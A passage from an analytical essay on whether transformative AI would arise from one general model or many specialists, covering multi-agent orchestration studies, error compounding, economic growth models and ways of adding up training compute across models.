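correlation = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²).

When σ² is 2.7 times τ², the correlation is 0.73, the same as Epoch AI's median, even though learning law doesn't help with chemistry in this example. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task and that this raises some of the correlations.

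Epoch AI suggested testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual. Robot control is a reasonable candidate, and the results are mixed. Among 21 language models in Playground's index, the better coders were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which fits a deep world. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds of beating another model by nine. Almost all of this gap remains after also allowing for general intelligence scores. Gemini's newest model improved on its predecessor at coding much more than Astra improved on its own, but gained only 70 points at robot control, compared with Astra's 317.

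Playground suggests, but can't confirm from public results, that some companies now train their general models specifically for robots. If so, a general model beat the specialists partly because it had specialised training itself.

Other researchers have counted the abilities differently. *ADELE technical blog* mentions a 2023 study that found three factors behind language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year that found only one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces Epoch AI's single scale with four, partly because some tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, are trivial for people but hard for models.

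The analyses also leave out the specialised models. AlphaFold can't answer a question about law and GraphCast can't repair software, so neither could be included in a table of scores across many subjects. A strong general factor among language models means that the ones good at some tests tend to be good at others, but it doesn't show whether any of them could forecast the weather. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes a related point about psychology, where "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has.

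General models could keep beating specialised ones even in a contingent world, as long as their developers paid for training in one field after another. Developers would probably start with fields that have many customers and answers that are easy to check, as they did with programming. Smaller fields would come later, and until then a specialised model might be the only good one available.

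## How well can many models be made to work together?

AlphaFold and GraphCast each do one part of a larger job, so their effect on the economy depends partly on what connects them to the rest of it. An orchestrator connects models by dividing a job into parts, choosing a model or tool for each part, passing on the information each one needs, checking what comes back and combining the results. Any of these steps can go wrong, and small mistakes add up quickly in a long job.

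### How Biomni plans an experiment

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Biomni, the Stanford system that Drexler gave as an example. They first had a language model read 100 recent papers in each of 25 fields of biology and list the tasks, software and databases that researchers relied on. People then chose which specialised tools to build. They left out anything a language model could do by writing a few lines of code, and every tool had to pass a test.

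In one trial, a scientist asked Biomni to prepare a gene-editing experiment on a human gene called B2M. This meant designing a short RNA guide for the editing tool and inserting the matching DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A general language model did most of the work:

1. It wrote a numbered plan, which it could revise as results came in.
2. A separate language model picked out the relevant tools and databases, so the main model didn't have to read descriptions of all 300 or so.
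3. The main model wrote code that called these tools and used their results in later steps. One tool examined the plasmid, for example, and another designed three possible guides.
4. Biomni checked the design by simulating the finished plasmid, and planned a laboratory test to confirm that the DNA was in the right place.
5. It combined everything into instructions for the laboratory.

According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, Biomni also uses a second copy of the language model to check each intermediate result. The second copy triggers a repeat if the first seems to have followed a bad procedure or made something up.

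The scientist followed the instructions exactly, and both bacterial colonies tested contained the right DNA. In a separate comparison on ten similar design tasks, reviewers who didn't know who had produced each design rated Biomni's as highly as those of a researcher with more than five years' experience.

Access to tools made a large difference. Biomni correctly answered 74.4% of a set of questions about biological databases. Human experts got 74.7% right, and a simpler agent that could also write code got 40.8%. On eight research tasks, such as diagnosing rare diseases, Biomni scored on average about five times as high as a language model without tools. On 52 very hard biology questions, it got only 17.3% right, and the model without tools got 6%.

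A later version of Biomni, published in *Science*, matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, finding disease-causing genes and suggesting new uses for drugs, according to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026). It took minutes to do work that takes people hours. Its developers say a scientist still has to verify the results, because Biomni can produce plausible but wrong ones.

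### Errors in a long chain

Suppose a job takes twenty steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The whole job then succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Twenty steps is realistic, since Biomni's average number of steps ranged from 6 to 24 depending on the task.

Checking helps only if it catches mistakes and something then corrects them. If that happens to a share c of the mistakes,

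success rate = (1 − 0.02 × (1 − c))^20.

The job succeeds 82% of the time if c is a half, and 96% of the time if c is 90%.

A system can also have several agents do each step and take a vote. If five agents each make mistakes 2% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 steps. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all five agents shared half of their mistakes, voting would still leave an error rate of about 1% per step, and the job would succeed only 82% of the time.

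*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives an example of voting. A planner divided the checking of a $47,832.15 invoice against a contract into eight steps. Five agents agreed on each of the first six. At the seventh, one agent added up a column wrongly, so the system expanded the vote to nine agents, and the correct total won by eight votes to one. The system correctly found an overcharge of $234.18. A spreadsheet would have added up the column correctly the first time, so good orchestration also involves deciding when not to use a language model.

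Some mistakes are hard to notice because the output looks normal. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a test with nine invoices in which checking agents caught three errors in reading the documents. Without these checks, the system would have produced properly formatted tables with important values missing.

Even when an agent notices a problem, it may not do anything useful about it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent trying to buy eight tents. The seller's agent would promise only two. The buyer's agent correctly pointed out that this conflicted with the seller's public shipping schedule, but then abandoned the purchase. In another case, an agent holding a payment had decisive evidence of a delivery problem but kept the money on hold instead of refunding the buyer.

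Biomni's published results include what looks like an uncaught error. The system analysed wearable-sensor data and reported that people's temperature rose by an average of 2.19°C after meals, with individual figures as high as 15.56°C. The sensors measured skin temperature, which varies more than body temperature, but a meal doesn't raise it by 15°C. A loose sensor or a move to a warmer room is a more likely explanation. Such readings may also have inflated the average, which is twice the median. Huang and colleagues instead present the variation as a sign of differences in metabolism.

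### When does a team beat one agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
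- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents talk to one another.

The table gives average success rates. A few of the figures for the worst team are approximate.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
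| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis gained the most because it divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

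The planning tasks involved making objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up much of the budget.

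Working in a team made almost no difference on average across all the tasks and types of team. The results for software repair and command-line work are less certain, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems.

The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage, because a company might use a team precisely to spend more computing on a problem than one agent can use in the time available. The study tested whether dividing a given budget among several agents helps, which is the fairer comparison for anyone worried about cost, but it didn't measure how much a team could achieve with a larger budget.

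The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), emphasises the rule of thumb that adding agents probably won't help if a single agent already succeeds at more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The rule was right in 94% of cases for software repair and command-line work. Office work was an exception, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time but debating teams still did slightly better.

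The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would score above 45% on more of these tasks. Teams would then be most useful on harder problems that single agents still usually fail.

Kim and colleagues also provide some evidence on Ngo's worry that information gets lost when agents share a task. Centralised teams lost relevant facts less often than single agents did, with an error rate of about 8% compared with 16% to 25%. Working in teams introduced a new kind of error, in which agents misunderstood messages or got in each other's way. This was rare in centralised teams, at 1.8%, but rose to 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had more complicated rules for communication.

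Teams whose members checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. If checking removed that share of the mistakes from the twenty-step job, its success rate would rise only from 67% to 73%. The study's finding that independent teams multiply errors by 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents.

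Larger teams also spend more of their time communicating. Single agents took about seven turns per task and centralised teams took about 28. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts about 157 for a team of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in software development, where computing used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. A very large team could avoid much of this overhead if its members rarely needed to communicate, for example because each was trying a different approach to the same problem.

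### Tests on supplier invoices

Invoice processing is easier to divide into fixed steps than research is. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* describes tests from an MIT master's project, carried out with a company that handles over $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. Agents had to investigate and correct errors in 44 invoices, and pass any they couldn't resolve to a person.

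Of 44 invoices, the most expensive combination of models resolved 91%, a budget combination 95% and a mid-priced one 100%. Every failure involved deciding whether two invoices were duplicates, which required weighing five competing rules. Teo thinks the strongest model hesitated too much over borderline cases. That may be right, but the best and worst combinations differed by only four invoices, so chance could also explain the ranking.

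When Teo's team kept the expensive reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents, the system needed about 68% more computation per invoice, because the reasoning model had to clean up badly extracted text before it could start on the main problem. Using a cheaper specialist can therefore increase the total computation if another model has to correct its work.

The team also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor checked each result and could send it back. Both resolved the same invoices, but the supervised system was slower and used more computation. The errors were clearly defined, however, and Teo accepts that a supervisor might be more useful on ambiguous ones.

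### Teams of copies and teams of specialists

In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, the agents in each team were copies of one model with different instructions. The large improvement in financial analysis is therefore evidence that dividing up the work helps, but not that training a different model for each part would help.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing patients, also sounds more like a team of specialists than it is. In the version Microsoft described in 2025, one language model plays all five doctors on a panel. One doctor keeps track of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading theory. With OpenAI's o3 in all five roles and no specialised training, the panel diagnosed about 80% of a set of difficult published cases. That was hardly more than o3 diagnosed alone, but the panel spent about 70% less on tests.

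Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams that mixed different models on the web research tasks. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the strong model. Mixed teams that debated as equals did two points better, mostly because of their stronger members. But these were all general models, and Kim and colleagues leave teams of models trained for different fields to future research. We can therefore learn little from their results about how well a contracts model and a chemistry model would work together.

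Liao and colleagues make a mathematical case for specialists, but they largely assume that this problem doesn't arise. In their main comparison with a general model, they treat mistakes in choosing a specialist as negligible. Yet if a system chose the wrong specialist at 2% of steps, it would complete a twenty-step job without a wrong choice only 67% of the time, however good the specialists were.

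### Does the coordinator have to be a strong general model?

Drexler writes in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that an orchestrator could direct enormous resources while having minimal capabilities itself. One of Kim and colleagues' results gives this some support. Centralised teams did better with strong agents doing the work than with a strong agent in charge. With Anthropic's models, a weaker orchestrator directing stronger agents scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong.

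But the weaker orchestrator was Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the best general models available in early 2025. It was only a few months behind, and the study didn't test an orchestrator with minimal capabilities. The advantage also didn't appear with OpenAI's or Google's models, which did worse in mixed teams.

Routine work supports Drexler better. In the invoice tests, people decided in advance which agent would act at each stage, and this fixed sequence did as well as the supervised one. A company that repeats the same job thousands of times can have engineers work out the coordination once and write it into ordinary software. Much of the economy consists of jobs like this, though they produce exceptions that somebody has to handle.

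Research is different because the plan changes with the results. Biomni's language model has to understand a scientist's question, choose among hundreds of tools, write code to connect them, repair that code when it fails and interpret the output. These tasks require language, programming and a good deal of biology. A model that could do them all would be a general model, even if it relied on AlphaFold to predict protein structures.

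The software around a model also affects how well it performs. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* reports that the commercial version of Biomni scored 52.2% on a test of biological data analysis, while Claude Code, a general coding agent running Opus 4.6, scored 39.5%. Phylo makes the commercial version, so it had an interest in the result. A later test, *BiomniBench*, marks each step of an agent's work as well as the final answer. Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni* reports that the best published score was 73.3 out of 100, by Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and that changing the software affected scores more than moving to a newer model. Good software can make up for a somewhat older model, but these results don't show that it could make up for a small or narrow one.

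In some kinds of coordination, the capability of the model matters most. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested agents on the Beer Game, a simulation in which each stage of a supply chain decides how much to order from the next. They found that the model's capability had a larger effect than the rules it had to follow, how much data the agents shared or the wording of their instructions.

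On this evidence, engineers can coordinate specialised models for predictable work without a strong general model, but open-ended work still seems to need one. If so, version (c) of the many-models idea, in which a general model calls on specialists, would still depend on a large training run, and a forecast would have to include it.

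## How much work must be covered before growth changes?

Suppose a company takes 3.5 years to find a drug candidate, and trials and approval take another 10.5. A model that found candidates instantly would cut the total from 14 years to 10.5. The company would develop drugs 1.33 times as fast, and no further improvement to the model could raise that figure.

### The speed-up limit

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share u of a process stays at its old speed, the whole process can become at most 1/u times faster. Covering 50% of the work gives at most a twofold speed-up, and covering 90% gives at most a tenfold one. If AI makes the covered part k times faster instead of instant,

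speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u)/k).

With 90% coverage and k = 10, the process runs only 5.3 times as fast.

You can't find the value of a set of specialists by adding up their separate values. Suppose a process takes 100 days and each of two specialists can instantly do a different 45 days of it. Either one alone cuts the process to 55 days, making it 1.8 times as fast. Together they cut it to 10 days, making it ten times as fast. The second specialist added saves the same 45 days as the first, but multiplies the speed by 5.5. The first few specialists in a field may therefore look disappointing, and their results are a poor guide to what a nearly complete set could do.

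### How easily one kind of work replaces another

The speed-up limit assumes that each product needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. People can often change those amounts. For example, a hospital with free, unlimited diagnosis but too few nurses might test more people early, so that fewer of them need a bed.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the kinds of work must be used in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, enough of one kind can make up for any shortage of another. Between 0 and 1, every kind is essential, and the scarcest kinds, which economists call "weak links", limit total output.

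Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the amounts of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

With two tasks and σ = 1/2, this simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy does 2 units of each task, total output is 1. If AI then supplies an unlimited amount of the first task, total output rises only to 2, the amount of the second task.

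In general, when AI supplies unlimited amounts of some tasks and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/u)^(σ/(1−σ)),

where u is the share of spending that goes to all the other tasks. At σ = 1/2 this equals 1/u, the speed-up limit. The same coverage has very different effects at other values:

| Share of spending covered | Hard substitution (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | Easier substitution (σ = 0.75) |
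|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The first two rows are examples from Jones and Tonetti. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and they use a third as a rough figure for all cognitive work. With their preferred σ of 0.3, AI that did unlimited cognitive work would make the economy a little under 20% larger.

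That is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If AI took over accounting and programming, accountants and programmers could move to work that AI can't do, and more of that work would get done. If they all moved and were as productive as the people already in those jobs, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.3, covering a third of spending would then raise output by almost 80%, and covering 90% would multiply it by 27 rather than 2.7. Jones and Tonetti use the larger exponent in their growth model, where labour can move between tasks. Accountants would take time to become electricians or nurses, so the actual effect is probably somewhere in between.

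These formulas give a rough estimate of how much work AI must cover. Under Cotra's definition of transformative AI, the economy doubles every two and a half years, so it grows 16-fold in ten years. Ordinary growth would multiply it by about 1.3, which leaves a factor of about 12 for AI to supply. To do that, AI must cover 56% of spending at σ = 0.75 and 92% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3, it must cover 99.7% if nobody changes jobs and 83% if everybody can.

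A shorter burst of growth requires less coverage, about 46% at σ = 0.5 for a single doubling in two and a half years. All these figures rest on the assumption that AI's output is unlimited. It actually depends on chips, electricity and robots, so the figures are too low in that respect. They also leave out any effect of AI on the pace of research, which may make them too high.

### What growth models predict

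Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. For example, computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti find some historical support for this. They estimate that the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. If that is right, most of the benefit came from using machines for more kinds of work, rather than from better machines for the same work. A mediocre model in a field that has none might then be worth more than a better model in a field that already has a good one.

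The estimate depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each task machines did in different years. They conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

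They use the same framework to simulate two futures. In one, automation continues at its historical pace across the economy. Growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is then close to 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060. But if people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

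Even in the fast simulation, growth in 2040 is less than a third of Cotra's threshold. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version in which growth reaches 13% that year, but predicts at least 30% on the grounds that automation will happen earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Both explanations could be right, since weak links matter most while some remain, and the two sides expect that period to last for very different lengths of time.

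*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) connects coverage directly to computing. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to perform each one, which is running compute rather than training compute. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises steadily as computing improves.

The results depend on whether there is an upper limit to how much compute a task can need. If there is no limit, some work always remains for people, and the simulated economy grows at about 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. If there is a limit, perhaps because the human brain has one, machines eventually reach it and can do every task. Growth then settles at 18% a year.

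That 18% is below Cotra's threshold, even with every task automated. The figure depends on Korinek and Suh's assumptions about how productive capital is and how much people save. Automating a task also adds little if there are too few machines to do it. In two of Korinek and Suh's examples, full automation doubles output when capital is scarce and multiplies it by eleven when capital is plentiful.

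Another of their scenarios resembles a world of specialised models. AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail that it can't do. Wages collapse at first because too many workers are suddenly competing for the remaining tasks. Wages start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough capital to make human work scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also respond to the worry that new jobs will keep appearing for which no specialist exists. They argue that a new job is usually a new combination of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A set of specialists that covered those tasks could do the new job without further training, if something could work out how to combine them.

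A single threshold describes general models better than specialised ones. Once a general model is capable enough, many tasks become automatable at about the same time. With specialised models, a task that needs very little compute might still go years without a model, because nobody has collected the data or because the market is too small to cover the cost. The long tail could then include easy tasks that nobody has bothered with as well as hard ones.

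Other economists have estimated the effect of AI over about a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first estimate would make the economy less than 1% larger and the second about 7% larger, and both effects are far too small to be transformative.

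### The effect on productivity so far

AI has clearly raised spending, but its effect on productivity is much harder to see. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Both figures measure extra demand for goods and services and leave out any gain from using AI at work, for which Furman considers the evidence "debatable and not large".

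Furman also roughly estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since the end of 2019, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. US labour productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, so AI would account for less than a twentieth of the increase. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

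Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

This fits the weak-links view, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would keep the effect small even if AI could do most of their work. Furman guesses that perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use it well and are getting large gains, while others are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out what to do with it.

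### Specialists that speed up research

The analysis so far has weighted each task by what people spend on it. Karnofsky's case for transformative AI treats research as an exception. Automating scientific and technological progress might be enough by itself to be transformative, because new technology makes all other work more productive. Rich countries spend roughly 3% of their output on research and development. By the formula above, unlimited research would raise output by only about 3% at σ = 1/2, but the formula leaves out the effects of what the research discovers.

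Jones and Tonetti include research in their growth model, where better machines lead to more ideas, which lead to better machines. But they assume that producing ideas takes the same mix of tasks as producing everything else, so research in the model can't be automated much earlier than nursing or construction. Their finding that growth changes slowly therefore doesn't cover the case where research is automated much earlier.

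*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one area of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together are stronger than the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

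If this simulation is even roughly right, a small set of models could transform the economy while they still couldn't do most work. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but the argument between Jones and his critics is largely about how fast it will advance.

AI can speed up some fields of science more than others. For research to go ten times as fast, the parts that AI can't speed up must take no more than a tenth of the original time. Drug development doesn't meet this condition because clinical trials take too long. AI research is more promising, because nearly all of it takes place on computers and many of its results are easy to check.

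### Which parts of the loop has AI taken over?

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three feedback loops, in which AI can improve the software used to build AI, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Forethought estimates the probability that each loop would keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the highest probability, but it would also require AI to cover the most work, because producing more chips means building factories, running them and supplying them with power, which is more than a few specialised programs could do.

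Coding is the most automated part of AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but the companies evidently find these models worth the computing.

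AI is also starting to take over research decisions. When Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of its researchers, its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Models often beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models still fail most complex debugging problems.

Chip design is further behind, because people still do much of the verification and a factory still has to make the chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that feedback in this field is older than modern AI, because better chips have long made chip-design software better. That never caused an explosion, presumably because people still did most of the work in each cycle.

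Experiments are the hardest part of AI research to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A model can propose new training methods quickly, but testing them takes chips. If large experiments are necessary, a chip shortage could slow the software loop even when AI does all the cognitive work.

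### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort seems to produce about 1% more efficiency.
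2. Each extra point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required them to become about nine times as productive.

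Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true figure were 1.6, as *My picture of the present in AI* estimates for research engineers, the gain would be only 3% per point. But these are averages, and Cunningham and colleagues think each new point is now worth more than the last. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

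The speed-up limit also applies inside AI research. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, and progress would stall until somebody improved the other process. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

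### Can a narrow set close it?

The software loop needs AI to write code, read papers, plan experiments and interpret the results. This is a small part of the economy's work, so AI could cover it long before it could do half of all jobs. But the models doing this work today are mostly general ones, such as Claude. General models can automate a narrow field, and open-ended work such as planning new research still seems to need broad knowledge. The research argument is therefore a good reason to think that transformative AI needs less coverage than the speed-up limit suggests, but a weaker reason to expect it to consist of specialised models.

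A closed software loop might also speed up AI research without speeding up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad abilities, which raise economic output, and the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. An AI that made training a thousand times more efficient would still have data only on the protein structures that laboratories had measured, and might be no better than today's models at calming a frightened patient. Progress might then be very fast in mathematics and software but slow in fields where results are hard to check.

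Whether this gap would last depends on what the research finds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. AI could then take over fields where data is scarce, and its coverage might quickly rise from a small share of the economy's work to most of it.

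## How should a forecast add up compute across many models?

If specialised models transform the economy together, a forecaster must get one date from the training compute of many models. An aggregation rule combines those amounts into a single requirement, which the forecaster can compare with the compute developers can afford. Four rules are reasonable, and each fits a different way of building the models. The worked totals below are illustrations, not published estimates.

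### Four aggregation rules

The simplest rule adds up the training costs of all N models:

required compute = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N.

Adding up training compute is appropriate when the models are narrow and each is trained separately from scratch. A thousand specialised models trained with 10^24 FLOP each, roughly what the protein model ESM3 used, would need 10^27 FLOP in total.

A forecaster could instead count only the most expensive model:

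required compute = the largest of c₁, c₂, … c_N.

Counting only the largest run gives 10^24 FLOP for the same thousand specialists, a thousandth of the sum. This makes sense if a different company pays for each model, because the set is then complete once somebody can afford the most expensive one. Regulators also look at models one at a time. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU's AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Each of the thousand specialists would use a tenth of that threshold, although their combined compute is a hundred times the threshold.

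If developers adapt all the specialists from one base model, the forecaster should count the base once and add the further training for each specialist:

required compute = B + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N.

If training the base model takes 10^26 FLOP and each of 1,000 specialists takes another 10^23, the total is 2 × 10^26, half of it for the base. The base's share would be over 90% with 100 specialists and about 9% with 10,000. The same formula works for a general model that calls on separately trained tools, if the tools' training compute replaces the specialists' additional compute.

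These three rules all assume that the forecaster already knows which models are needed. The fourth rule chooses them:

required compute = the lowest total cost of any set of models that covers enough work.

How much work AI must be able to do to count as transformative depends mainly on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Suppose there are 1,000 equally valuable kinds of work, each needing its own specialist model. Each specialist takes 10^23 FLOP to train for 900 of them, 10^25 for another 90, and 10^27 for the last ten.

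| Required coverage | Cheapest set of specialists (FLOP) | Largest run in the set (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 × 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 95% | 5.9 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 99% | 9.9 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 100% | 1.1 × 10^28 | 10^27 |

The last 1% of the work takes ten times as much compute as all the rest. Now suppose a developer could also use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general model that does the 900 kinds of work that take the least compute and 50 of the next 90. At 90% coverage, the specialists still take less compute than the general model. At 95%, the general model alone takes about half as much as the specialists. At 99%, the combination that takes the least compute is the general model plus 40 specialists, which takes 7 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

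This rule is the best in principle because it doesn't assume that the answer is one model or many. It is also the hardest to use. It requires a compute estimate for every kind of work, including kinds that nobody has yet trained a model to do, and real models overlap in ways that make it hard to find the combination that needs the least compute.

### How unequal are the costs?

The total training compute across many models can be much larger than the largest run or close to it, depending on how much the runs vary in size. If 100 models each take the same compute to train, the total is 100 times the largest run. If the runs vary a lot, the largest can account for most of the total.

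Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the models' compute requirements follow a bell curve. The spread is then the curve's standard deviation, measured in orders of magnitude.

| Spread of costs | Average ratio of the sum to the largest, for 100 models |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Half an order of magnitude | about 11 |
| One order of magnitude | about 4 |
| Two orders of magnitude | about 1.9 |

If compute varies across models with a spread of two orders of magnitude, even 1,000 models together need only about 2.6 times as much compute as the one that needs the most. Adding up the compute therefore makes little difference for a forecaster who expects this much variation.

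The difficulty is then to estimate how much compute the most compute-intensive model needs. With 100 models and the same spread, it typically needs about 80,000 times as much as the median one, so data on ordinary specialists are little help in estimating it. The total also depends heavily on the required coverage, since leaving out the five most compute-intensive models would typically cut it by a factor of about 20.

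Training compute does vary widely among the models developers have trained. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that a few models each year use close to that year's maximum and many use much less, and that this pattern has been fairly consistent since 2010. In its median projection, all of a year's notable models together use about five times as much training compute as the largest one. That ratio is close to what a spread of one order of magnitude would produce.

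However, developers chose to train these models with the money they had, and nobody selected them to cover the economy's work. A set that did cover it could include a few jobs far more expensive than anything developers have attempted. The projection also leaves out many small models, but these would add little to the total.

### A precedent inside one model

Cotra faced a similar problem with a single model. A transformative model would have to learn some skills where feedback arrives within a second and others where it takes years, but the formula for training compute uses a single average horizon. Cotra describes three ways to think about that average.

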